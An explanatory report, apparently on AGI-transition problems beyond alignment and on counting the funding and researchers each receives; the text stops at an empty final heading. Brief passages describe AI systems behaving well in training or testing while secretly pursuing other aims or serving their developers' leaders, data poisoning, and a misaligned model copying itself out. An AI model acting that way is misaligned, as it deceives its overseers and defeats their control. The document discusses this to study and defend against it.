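# Funding and Researchers for AGI-Transition Problems Other Than Alignment

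## The claim that other AGI problems are more neglected than alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people can. Companies are racing to build it, and a research field called AI safety has developed around the risk that they will lose control of what they build. Since at least 2023, some researchers have argued that this field covers only some of the problems AGI could cause. Most of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and time do the most good. They ask who would control powerful AI, whether AI systems could themselves deserve moral consideration, and who may claim resources in space. They argue that these questions attract far less funding and far fewer researchers than alignment, the technical work of making AI systems pursue the right goals, so an additional dollar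 or researcher would do more good there.

### AGI, the intelligence explosion and alignment

Definitions of AGI differ in how much they require. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) requires a system to outperform at least 90 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Will MacAskill is a philosopher and a founding figure of effective altruism who works at Forethought, the research group that produced the paper. Later that year, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025) set a higher bar for "full" AGI, requiring a system to perform almost any cognitive task at expert level, at lower cost than the expert, and to learn as efficiently as the expert does.

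An intelligence explosion is the very rapid progress that might follow once AI can do research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for one by comparing the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 percent a year. In early 2025, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends increase the number of AI "researchers" the world can run about 25-fold a year. While AI contributes little to research, that growth barely affects the total. But if AI effort matched human effort and the trend held for one more year, total effort would rise about thirteenfold, from twice human effort to about 26 times. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress to follow in less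 than a decade. They acknowledge that the trends could stop, but think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century.

People and institutions would not speed up to match the faster pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that at ten times the historical pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev.

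Technical alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. The worry is that a system more capable than its overseers could behave well in training while pursuing other aims, then act on them once nobody can stop it. The extreme outcome is AI takeover, in which AI systems permanently disempower humanity. Most published counts of money and people cover a wider category, technical AI safety, which also includes interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluations, robustness and work against misuse.

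Solving alignment would ensure that an AI system does what somebody intends, but it would not determine who that person is or whether their intentions are good. A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders or change sides. A fully automated army that was perfectly aligned with the dictator's commands would remove that check.

MacAskill and Moorhouse only partly accept the argument that we should solve alignment first and leave everything else to an aligned superintelligence (AI far smarter than any human). They agree that some work can wait. Hand-searching for drug candidates makes little sense if AI will soon do it far better, and they see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology. But they think other problems need attention sooner. A group could use AI of middling ability to seize a country, and a later superintelligence would not help because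 the group would control it. Treaties take years to negotiate, and early rules may last; the last major agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to share.

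*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists power concentration and epistemic disruption among the problems that may arrive before superintelligence can help. For digital minds and space governance, the concern is that the chance to set good rules will pass early. These arguments support doing some work now, but they do not establish how much, or how that work compares with another year of alignment research.

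### The problems on the other side

Non-alignment problems are those that the arrival of AGI would raise even if AI systems reliably did what they were meant to do. The argument that these problems are more neglected than alignment is mostly about four of them.

Digital minds are AI systems that may have experiences or interests of their own. There is no agreed test for whether a system has them, so it is unclear how these systems should be treated. Existing rules fit them badly. For example, if every running copy of an AI system had one vote, the systems that copied themselves fastest would gain most of the political power. *Digital minds a quickstart guide* summarises a 2025 survey of 67 experts, most of whom thought it at least 50 percent likely that computer systems with subjective experience would exist by 2050.

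AI-enabled power concentration means a small group using AI to gain extreme and unchecked power over everyone else. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of secret loyalties. In this scenario, a company's leaders build AI systems that behave normally under testing but secretly serve those leaders. Governments and armed forces adopt the systems or their successors, and the leaders then use them to stage a coup.

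Space governance concerns who may claim and use resources beyond Earth. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a company or country that used AI to build industry in space first could outgrow all its rivals without attacking any of them. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* proposes seeking international agreement that the Outer Space Treaty already makes seizing space resources in this way illegal.

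Epistemic disruption is damage or upheaval that AI causes in how people form beliefs, reason together and make decisions. Easily produced, tailored persuasion could spread falsehoods, and people who learn to distrust it might also reject accurate information from AI systems. AI can also weaken false beliefs. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with the language model GPT-4 cut people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the change lasted a couple of months.

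Two other topics that come up often are AI character and gradual disempowerment. AI character is the question of how AI systems ought to behave where their instructions conflict or run out. For example, a system might have to obey both the US Constitution and the President, and the President might give an order that may breach the Constitution. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence that happens without any AI system seizing power. Firms and governments hand over one function after another because AI does it better, until people have little say left.

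These problems are connected to alignment and to each other. Legal rights for AI systems might reduce their incentive to seize power, or might put them in a stronger position to do so. Research on AI character overlaps with alignment research, because someone has to choose an AI system's goals before instilling them.

### How the claim took shape

*Memo on some neglected topics* (Finnveden, 2023) contains an early version of this claim. Lukas Finnveden wrote it for a meeting of effective altruism organisers, who wanted to know how far to concentrate their recruiting on AI safety. The memo covered the moral value of AI systems, persuasion that derails human deliberation, and governments' ability to keep up with explosive growth. Finnveden guessed that the movement had done fewer than ten full-time years of work on deliberation going wrong, counting only work that took very fast technological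 change into account. The estimate covered only that topic and left out a great deal of older research on propaganda and public reasoning.

MacAskill and Moorhouse widened the frame in March 2025. They use the term "grand challenges" for developments whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life, and they group them under ten headings:

- AI takeover
- highly destructive technologies, such as engineered pathogens and swarms of tiny armed drones
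- power-concentrating mechanisms
- value lock-in mechanisms, which let a regime fix its values in place for a very long time
- AI agents and digital minds
- space governance
- new competitive pressures, including races that reward whoever takes the most risks with safety
- epistemic disruption
- abundance, where the challenge is to capture and share enormous gains
- unknown unknowns

The March 2025 paper describes this broader set as "alarmingly neglected" in its conclusion. It gives no funding or staff figures to support this, and it also calls the risk of AI takeover much more neglected than it should be. Based on this paper alone, one could therefore argue that every problem on the list needs more resources, including alignment.

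MacAskill's October 2025 essay sets out sixteen cause areas for effective altruism in place of the five that had dominated it (global health, factory farming, AI safety, biological risk and work on the movement itself). Most of the additions are AGI problems other than alignment. MacAskill calls these areas unusually neglected, and judges that a person who enters one generally adds more value than the next person to join technical safety or safety governance. He also thinks that, taken together, the AGI problems other than technical alignment and biological risk matter at least as much as those two do.

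His evidence of neglect is about recruitment and incentives. Fellowships such as MATS train a steady supply of new safety researchers, while for many of the other areas the pipeline is "almost nonexistent". A new technical safety researcher could earn around $1 million a year at some employers, counting equity, while a public campaigner earns far less and faces more hostility. These observations make a gap plausible but don't measure it, since the number of people entering a field is little guide to how many already work in it. The comparison group is also wider than technical alignment, because it includes safety governance.

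MacAskill asks for a fairly modest change. He suggests that perhaps 15 percent of people in the movement should work mainly outside its traditional causes for now, rising to 30 percent or more. He adds that the newer areas cannot yet make good use of many recruits. He concedes that his case looks weak to anyone who thinks AI takeover is very likely, but reports that several people who think it much more likely than he does agree with him to some degree.

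Others have made similar judgments. *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds* describes work on digital minds as extremely neglected relative to AI safety, global health and animal welfare. By mid-2026 80,000 Hours listed extreme power concentration among its core problems, with digital minds, gradual disempowerment and space governance under "emerging priorities". MacAskill repeated the claim in an interview recorded in February 2026, and Wiblin (2026), in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, summarises the areas MacAskill now considers neglected: AI rights and welfare, AI character, power concentration, and alignment research that takes superintelligence seriously instead of just improving today's models. The last entry complicates the contrast, because part of alignment research could be as short of people as any of the other problems,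 even if the total for the field is large.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists usually compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance, or scale, is how much good solving the problem would do. Tractability, or solvability, is how far additional effort would go towards solving it. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already receives. It counts in a problem's favour because the first people to work on a problem can usually take the most promising projects, so later arrivals have to look harder for good ones. A formula makes this precise by defining neglectedness as the proportional increase in resources from adding one more unit.

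A problem can rate high on scale and neglectedness without rating high on solvability. 80,000 Hours rates power concentration as highly neglected and potentially enormous in scale, since it could leave almost everyone without a political voice. It is much less sure about solvability, because so few people have tried anything that nobody knows what works. Finnveden similarly rated the topics in the 2023 memo as equal to alignment in importance, more neglected and probably less tractable. That neglectedness rating counts only work done so far. If many cheap AI researchers will soon work on these topics, much of the labour the topics will ever get is still to come, and today's shortage matters less.

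In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2025), Michael Dickens agrees that the problems are real and that AI companies are mostly ignoring them, but doubts they are tractable. He compares them to philosophical questions that have seen little progress in 300 years, expects no meaningful progress in the next ten, and thinks a pause in AI development would be a better answer than more research. One commenter objected that if people can make headway on these problems, human-level AI can too. Both views weaken the case for hiring more researchers now, because the new researchers will achieve little before AGI arrives if Dickens is right, and AI may soon do much of their work if the commenter is right. Only work on problems that arrive early, or on rules that someone must set before capable AI exists, avoids both objections.

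The claim therefore has three parts, which people often repeat without distinguishing them. The first is that non-alignment problems receive fewer resources than technical alignment. The second is that the gap is large, perhaps tenfold or a hundredfold. A gap of a third would hardly matter, because the figures are so rough. The third is that the gap makes extra work on the neglected problems more valuable than extra work on alignment. Each part depends on the one before it, so testing the claim means counting the money and people on each side, then comparing the totals, and only then asking what one more dollar or researcher would achieve.

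## Deciding which work counts towards which problem

Counting the money and people behind a problem requires deciding which work belongs to it. An audit of an AI model might prevent a coup as well as an accident, and a neuroscientist's work may help research on digital minds even if the neuroscientist has never heard of that field. If two people classify such cases differently, one can reach a total several times the other's from the same list of grants.

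Sorting work by problem starts with choosing what to count, which can be organisations, projects, grants or people. The next choice is whether to judge each unit's relevance to a problem by its stated aim, its subject matter or its actual usefulness. Each unit is then labelled core, adjacent or outside. Core work deals specifically with the AGI-era form of the problem. Adjacent work belongs to an older or wider field that helps with the problem without aiming at it. Everything else is outside. A unit gets a separate label for each problem, so one project can be core to power concentration and adjacent to alignment.

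Foreign aid statistics have worked in much the same way for over twenty years. For each aid project, donor governments mark climate change as a "principal objective", a "significant objective" or "not targeted". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compiles the marks, and its *Results of the survey on the coefficients applied to Climate Change Rio* (2024) shows how governments turn them into money totals. Their experience is a useful check on AI counts, which are newer and much less formal.

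### Choosing the unit

Organisations are the easiest unit to count because they have websites and staff pages, but many do several kinds of work. The 2025 count of AI safety staff listed 25 full-time equivalents (FTEs) at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, and someone who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of that was relevant. Counting by organisation also misses specialists who work alone in university departments. Both errors matter more for a small field, where one wrongly classified centre can double the total.

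Counting by project is more accurate, but few organisations publish how their staff divide their time. Counting by grant is a reasonable compromise when the funder states a purpose. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), which covers grants from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, lists two teams at the research group Rethink Priorities separately, with $28,000 for AI strategy and $166,000 for "worldview investigation". But nearly all the fund's other grants are for general support, so they provide no more information than the organisation's name. Grant data also understate alignment work because they leave out the alignment staff whom AI companies pay from their own budgets.

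Counting people captures the work of part-timers, whose hours add up to full-time equivalents (FTEs). But it relies on how people describe themselves, and it counts someone with two affiliations twice unless the counter compares the lists. The best unit to count is usually the project or team. If that is impossible, a counter can multiply the whole organisation's total by the estimated share of its staff who do the relevant work.

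### Choosing the test

Sorting work by its stated aim is quick and reflects what researchers are trying to achieve. But the count then depends on branding, since it includes a lab that relabels its robustness research "AI safety" and misses a university group doing the same research under an older name.

The European Union's climate budget shows the risk of counting spending by its aims. The European Commission adapted the OECD's marks, giving full weight to spending expected to contribute significantly to climate goals and 40 percent weight to spending expected to contribute moderately. It reported €216 billion of climate spending for 2014–2020, or 20.1 percent of the budget. The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) reassessed the main programmes against evidence of their effects and found the total at least €72 billion too high, reducing the share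 to about 13 percent. The total also included €28 billion of "greening" payments to farmers, although a study published by the Commission had found their effect on emissions "highly uncertain, but probably low". The auditors let this amount stand because the payments complied with the method, which counted them because the scheme refers to climate objectives.

A test based on subject matter is easier to apply consistently. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sorts its medical research by computer, matching the text of each project against lists of terms that define 332 categories. But such a list picks up everything that uses the same vocabulary. A list for misinformation would include decades of communication research with no connection to AGI, so this test overstates the amount of work on any problem closely related to a large, older field.

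Donors ultimately care about usefulness, but nobody can observe it directly in fields this young, so a count based on it mostly reflects the counter's opinions. For example, someone who thought current alignment research was worthless would conclude that alignment receives no resources.

A workable compromise is to label work by its subject matter and account for its usefulness in the discount weight. A project that would make sense even if nobody expected AGI is normally adjacent at most. To count as adjacent rather than outside, a project should have a specific result that a researcher on the core problem would use. By the first criterion, a good deal of technical AI safety is also only adjacent to alignment, because AI companies would train chatbots to refuse harmful requests for commercial reasons alone.

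The problems compared also need to be similarly broad. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* points out that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. Malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is a particularly promising part of that field, and a motivated person could make almost any problem look better by changing its scope. Comparing digital minds with all of technical AI safety runs this risk, because some areas of alignment research have only a handful of staff and would also look very neglected on their own.

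### Work that serves two problems

Suppose, with invented figures, that funders spend $100 million on alignment alone and $10 million on another problem alone, plus $5 million on work that is core to both. There are several ways to handle the shared $5 million:

| Rule for the shared $5 million | Alignment | Other problem | Ratio | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign it to alignment | $105m | $10m | 10.5 | $115m |
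| Assign it to the other problem | $100m | $15m | 6.7 | $115m |
| Split it equally | $102.5m | $12.5m | 8.2 | $115m |
| Count it in full under both | $105m | $15m | 7.0 | $120m |

Assigning or splitting the money keeps the sum at the $115 million that funders spent, so the totals can be added and used in statements such as "a tenth of the money goes to the other problem". Counting the full amount towards each problem rules out both uses. But anyone who wants to know how much existing work helps with a problem needs the full count, because the whole $5 million helps with that problem whatever else it achieves.

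Counting shared work only towards alignment, the better-known field, is simple. In this case, it barely changes alignment's total but leaves out a third of the work that bears on the smaller problem. Splitting the work between the two problems avoids this, though the shares are usually guesses.

NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026) applies full counting to health research on a large scale. It includes a project under every category that fits, so the amounts do not add up to 100 percent of NIH's research funding. GAO's *National Institutes of Health*, a 2014 report by the US government's audit office, found that the average project fell into five or six categories. NIH officials told the auditors that the system was not designed to produce a total without duplicates, even for a single disease. Climate donors mostly avoid double counting. When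 an aid project serves both emissions cuts and adaptation to a warmer climate, they usually count it once, at the higher of its two marks.

A change in counting rules can also look like a change in spending. Starting with its figures for fiscal year 2025, NIH adopted a method that reduces double counting, and some categories shrank even though their funding hadn't been cut. NIH recalculated the two previous years for every category that changed by 2 percent or more. If the definition of AI safety work changes, counts from earlier years need to be recalculated in the same way before they are compared with newer ones.

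### The discount weight

The discount weight is the value of a unit of adjacent work as a fraction of a unit of core work. At a weight of 0.2, five adjacent researchers count as one core researcher. The total for a problem is then:

total = core work + (weight × adjacent work)

The weight is different from the share of an organisation's staff who do core work. If a quarter of a centre's staff study AI governance, the share is 0.25, but each of those people still counts in full.

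*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 essay, applied such a weight to alignment. It started from an estimated 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, then reduced that number by estimating how much ordinary AI research overlaps with short-term safety and how much short-term safety work carries over to AGI. It multiplied the result by 0.2, on the assumption that adjacent work is 80 percent less effective. Even after this discount, it estimated that academia's contribution was on the same order as that of the dedicated safety groups linked to effective altruism, although it expressed low confidence in the exact numbers.

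One person replied that the weight was far too generous, since the dedicated groups seemed to do about 70 percent of the work after adjusting for value. Another said that the same argument applies to almost any field. Universities employ many people who study animals, and some of that research is relevant to animal welfare, but nobody concludes that animal welfare is well funded.

The second reply is that the weight has to apply to alignment as well as to the problems it is compared with. In another invented case, alignment has 100 core and 500 adjacent researchers, and a second problem has 10 core and 500 adjacent. On core work alone, alignment has ten times as many people. If a sceptic adds adjacent work at a weight of 0.2 to the second problem only, that problem has 110 people to alignment's 100. Applying the weight to both gives alignment 200 and the second problem 110, so alignment has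 1.8 times as many. Supporters of the neglect claim can make the opposite mistake by counting all machine-learning robustness research towards alignment while ignoring consciousness science.

Donors have not agreed on a value for the weight. Among donors that use fixed rates, the OECD survey found that most count projects with climate as a "significant" objective at between 30 and 50 percent, but Czechia, Iceland, Poland and Slovenia count them at 100 percent. The same project can therefore add more than three times as much to Poland's climate total as to Canada's. Several donors that judge projects individually arrive at lower figures, most commonly 10 to 30 percent in Belgium, 10 or 20 percent in Finland, and 22 or 23 percent at France's main development agency. These donors fund different projects, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests, as does the EU audit, that convenient round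 numbers tend to be too high.

Reporting a range that starts from zero is therefore safer. Even a small weight matters when the adjacent field is very large. Applying a weight of 0.01 to 84,000 academics, with no filter for relevance, adds 840 people, which is more than the 2025 count for all of technical AI safety.

80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort instead. In its example of ageing, few institutes study the causes, but general biomedical research contributes a great deal and probably accounts for most of the progress. 80,000 Hours adjusts for this adjacent work later, when it assesses solvability, because doubling the direct effort will achieve less where other researchers have already tried many of the promising ideas. Either method works if applied to every problem, but using both penalises a problem twice for the same adjacent work.

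### Six hard cases

**Auditing a model for secret loyalties.** Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists ways to study models that secretly serve a particular actor, such as training these loyalties into a model and testing whether anyone can detect them. The methods come from alignment research, but if a company's leaders planted the loyalty, the model is doing what its developers intend, and solving alignment would not help. Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, also separate secret loyalties from misalignment that emerges unintentionally, because a secret loyalty serves a particular person, company or state. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends auditing models for secret loyalties as a defence against coups. These audits are core to power concentration and adjacent to alignment. General audits for any hidden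 goal are core to alignment and adjacent to power concentration.

The choice of test matters a lot. *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties* describes a group that set out to reduce the risk of a regime locking itself in, and now builds secretly loyal models and recruits machine-learning researchers. Its aim puts it under power concentration, but the 2025 staff count lists it as a technical AI safety organisation. Defences against data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data to plant a behaviour, are even harder to place. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* names foreign powers, company insiders and misaligned AI systems as possible attackers. This work is core to both power concentration and alignment, so a count whose totals must add up should split it between them.

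Who runs an audit can matter as well. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that the US executive branch has strong reasons to look for models that favour an AI company, but not for models that favour the executive branch itself. A government testing programme could therefore be large and still miss one of the main routes to a coup. Anyone counting its full budget towards power concentration should first check what it tests for.

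**Deciding an AI's character.** Choosing how a system should behave is a different job from making it behave that way. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* argues that the choice affects problems that would remain after technical alignment was solved, including power concentration and global conflict. MacAskill also lists AI character separately from AI safety. The choice is therefore core non-alignment work, and training the chosen character into a model is core alignment work. But MacAskill and Davidson's *The importance of AI character* (2026) also cites an effect on AI takeover, so deciding a character is adjacent to alignment too. If one team at a company both writes the rules and trains the model, it is best to split its time between the two categories.

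**Consciousness science.** Experiments on human perception or anaesthesia are adjacent to digital minds. Any test for consciousness in AI would probably use theories from this research, but the experiments would go ahead even if AI did not exist. A project that applies those theories to language models is core. Consciousness science as a whole is much larger than this core work, and 80,000 Hours describes the same pattern for ageing.

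**General misinformation research.** A study of how rumours spread on social media is adjacent to epistemic disruption, and a study of how well AI systems persuade people is core. The tests of aim and subject matter can conflict. For example, the experiment in which GPT-4 talked people out of conspiracy theories is core by subject matter, but someone judging by aim could file it under the psychology of conspiracy beliefs.

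Most **ordinary space law** is outside the problem. Work on satellite licensing, radio frequency allocation and liability for debris damage would help little with a sudden AI-driven race for resources. Work on who may own material mined from asteroids is adjacent, because it interprets treaty language that such a race would strain. It becomes core when it addresses what should happen if one company or country can expand into space far faster than everyone else.

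**Lab information security.** Routine corporate security is out of scope because AI companies would protect their trade secrets anyway. 80,000 Hours names internal information security as a promising remedy for power concentration, because it could stop people from training AI to advance their own interests. Controls that prevent an executive from secretly altering a training run are therefore core work on power concentration. Measures that stop a misaligned model from copying itself out of the company count towards technical AI safety. Protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from foreign thieves is adjacent to both. If a company's whole security budget were counted under either heading, it would dwarf everything else in this small field.

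### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants

An analyst who sorted the fund's 2025 recommendations by cause went through the websites of 89 organisations and assigned each to one or two areas. The analyst looked only at the previous two years of work, because many older grantees had moved into AI. The total was about $34.2 million:

| Area | Minimum | Maximum | Midpoint | Share of total |
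|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28.2m | $30.6m | $29.4m | 86% |
| Biosecurity | $2.3m | $2.9m | $2.6m | 7% |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $0.03m | $0.3m | $0.2m | 0.5% |
| Various | $1.3m | $2.9m | $2.1m | 6% |

The minimum for each area counts only grants to organisations that clearly worked mainly in that area. The maximum also includes the full grant to every organisation that had that area as one of two. The maximums add up to about $36.7 million, which counts about $2.5 million twice, while the minimums leave that money out. The midpoint counts half of each two-area grant towards each area, so the midpoints add up to the true total.

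The analyst expected corrections to move no category by more than a few percent. That is plausible for a category as broad as AI, but the 86 percent includes nearly every kind of AI work being compared here, on both alignment and other problems. Three of the largest grants went to organisations that don't mainly do technical alignment today. The AI Futures Project ($2,035,000) publishes forecasts and scenarios, the AI Policy Institute ($1,635,000) polls the public and lobbies for regulation, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ($1,607,000) moved from technical research to public advocacy in 2024. Removing these three lowers the share that could be technical alignment from 86 percent to about 70 percent, and the remainder still includes many other policy organisations.

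Some of the money also goes to non-alignment problems. Five of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants illustrate the difficulty of saying how much:

| Organisation | Recommended | Relevant work | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI & Democracy Foundation | $195,000 | Democratic control of AI | Core |
| Forethought | $103,000 | Power concentration, AI character, space governance | Core |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $777,000 | Secret loyalties, within a broad technology-policy programme | Part core |
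| ACS Research | $706,000 | Gradual disempowerment, alongside technical alignment | Part core |
| Rethink Priorities' worldview team | $166,000 | AI consciousness, alongside comparisons between causes | Part core |

Counting only the two organisations labelled core gives $298,000, or 0.9 percent of the round. Adding the other three in full gives $1,947,000, or 5.7 percent. If a fifth of each mixed grant paid for core work, the total would be about $628,000, or 1.8 percent. The highest figure is more than six times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from three general-support grants. The fund does not publish how those grants are divided.

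## Money and people going to technical alignment

Nobody publishes a total for technical alignment alone. The published figures cover either technical AI safety or all of AI safety, including policy and advocacy, so they include money that doesn't go to alignment. They also leave out most of what governments and AI companies spend. Philanthropic money is the best documented, and more than half of it comes through one funder.

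### Coefficient Giving's commitments

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, distributes money mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026, the organization was on track to commit over $1 billion for the year. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

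Bigger grants account for much of this growth. Coefficient Giving made most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution, started in August 2023 with $143,000, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). Manifund is a donation platform that also gives selected people budgets to grant as they see fit.

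Resolution is clearly core alignment work, but some of the other large grants are harder to classify. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are misaligned, is getting more than $70 million over two years, and that also belongs under alignment. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and is adding research on the economics of AI, is getting $68 million over three years, but little of that would count as alignment funding. A $10 million grant to start an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety is fieldbuilding, and its value to alignment depends on what the mathematicians choose to do.

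Even for a single year, Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety has at least four different totals. Two come from its own publications, the September post and the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of funders, adds up the other two from Coefficient Giving's public grants database.

| Total for 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|
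| $157m | Grants by the technical AI safety team |
| $324m | Database entries for the fund called Navigating Transformative AI |
| $351m | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| $409m | Database entries for the same fund plus a second fund for global catastrophic risks |

The highest total is 2.6 times the lowest. The $157 million is the closest to technical alignment, although it covers a wider category. It had more than tripled from $46 million in 2024, and its share of the broader commitments rose from 27 to 45 percent. According to the letter, better AI models had made safety experiments easier, so the main constraint was now a shortage of money and talent rather than of promising research directions.

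The database totals are incomplete and can change. Manifund found that they omit the Resolution and Redwood grants. Entries also move between years or categories. Over two weeks in September 2026, for example, the second fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million. In the autumn, the two funds' totals for 2026 came to only $287 million, less than Coefficient Giving had committed in August alone. The public grants therefore add up to less than a third of the money expected for the year.

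### Commitments and yearly spending

A commitment is money a funder has promised, which grantees often spend over several years. Redwood's grant averages about $35 million a year and Epoch AI's about $23 million. Resolution's $160 million grant would average $40 million a year if spent over four years.

Commitments and spending differ most when funding is growing quickly, and would match if commitments stayed the same from year to year. If grantees spend each year's commitments evenly over two years, starting in the year of the commitment, spending in 2026 would be half of the $351 million committed in 2025 plus half of the $1 billion committed in 2026, or about $676 million. If they take three years, it would be a third of the total committed from 2024 to 2026, or about $506 million. On these assumptions, commitments for 2026 are 1.5 to 2 times that year's spending. Even these spending figures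 may be too high, because recipients of the August grants had only four months of the year left.

A funder's announced commitments can far exceed what it has paid out. Manifund's bulletin cites a September 2026 report in Inside Philanthropy that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million.

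Commitments are still useful because they are what funders announce and they show where a field is heading. But a comparison needs the same measure for both fields. Comparing a three-year alignment grant with one year's budget for a digital minds group would triple the apparent gap.

### The other funders

The November 2026 edition of Manifund's bulletin lists thirteen funders. The amounts are often Manifund's best guesses from public information:

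| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | AI safety and other catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | "AI resilience", including model safety, biological and cyber defence, and AI's effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Grants it recommends to large donors, and its own funds |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems |
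| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100m | Safety and governance work in Europe and Asia |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Mostly extinction risk from AI, including efforts to restrict AI |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Projects chosen by a panel of evaluators for several donors |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Urgent gaps in AI safety |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Academic AI safety research |
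| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | Small grants to people and new projects |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not given | $10m | Individuals and early-stage organisations |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Projects that donors and regrantors pick |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Early-stage technical and governance work |
| Sum | $566m | $1,852m | |

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72 percent of the 2025 sum and 54 percent of the 2026 sum. Its main donor, Moskovitz, also supports some of the other funders. He is providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and has pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. The total for alignment would change if Moskovitz and Tuna changed their priorities.

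The bottom row is far too broad to use as the total for alignment. Astralis mainly builds capacity for safety and governance, and much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money goes to policy and advocacy. Some of the money even goes to the non-alignment problems this report covers. Macroscopic funds work on AI welfare, Longview has run a private fund for digital minds, GTR lists power concentration among its interests, and the Transformative AI Fund supports research on governance after AGI. Macroscopic's $100 million for 2026 also has to cover its animal welfare grants.

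The 2026 column includes both money already granted and forecasts of varying quality. The OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis account for $650 million of it, more than a third, and all four amounts are based on plans. Manifund guessed that the OpenAI Foundation's total for the year would reach $250 million, based on a June statement that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants. By November the foundation had not published a list of those grants. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring materials that Longview has since removed from its website.

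Forecasts made earlier in 2026 were mostly too low, which is a reason to doubt that the forecasts for the four funders are too generous. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main round but recommended $63 million. Lightcone Commons expected a first round of $15 million to $25 million and now expects about $45 million. Coefficient Giving's CEO wrote in March that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because some teams would focus on creating organisations that could absorb more money later. Six months later, Coefficient Giving was on track to nearly triple the previous year's commitments.

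Double counting is a smaller problem. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, which makes its own grants, so the same dollar can appear in both rows. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $2.8 million through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026, and the Transformative AI Fund's predecessor put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Even if all of BlueDot's grants came from Coefficient Giving, these overlaps would add up to about $16 million, less than 1 percent of the 2026 total. Longview's recommendations could also overlap with other rows, but Manifund does not expect double counting to change the overall picture.

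Manifund also runs a database of individual grants, which is good for finding out who funded an organisation, but a total for technical alignment taken from its cause labels would need checking by hand. The notes to Manifund's *Trace* (2026) warn that AI assigns most of the labels and may get them wrong, and that Manifund guesses totals for funders that do not report their grants. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, individual grants account for only 9 percent of the recorded money. *Announcing Trace* introduced the database in August 2026 with $2.8 billion of AI safety funding over all years, and by November the total was $3.5 billion. Some of that rise must reflect better coverage, since the number of funders in the database went from over 700 to over 800.

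### Governments and AI companies

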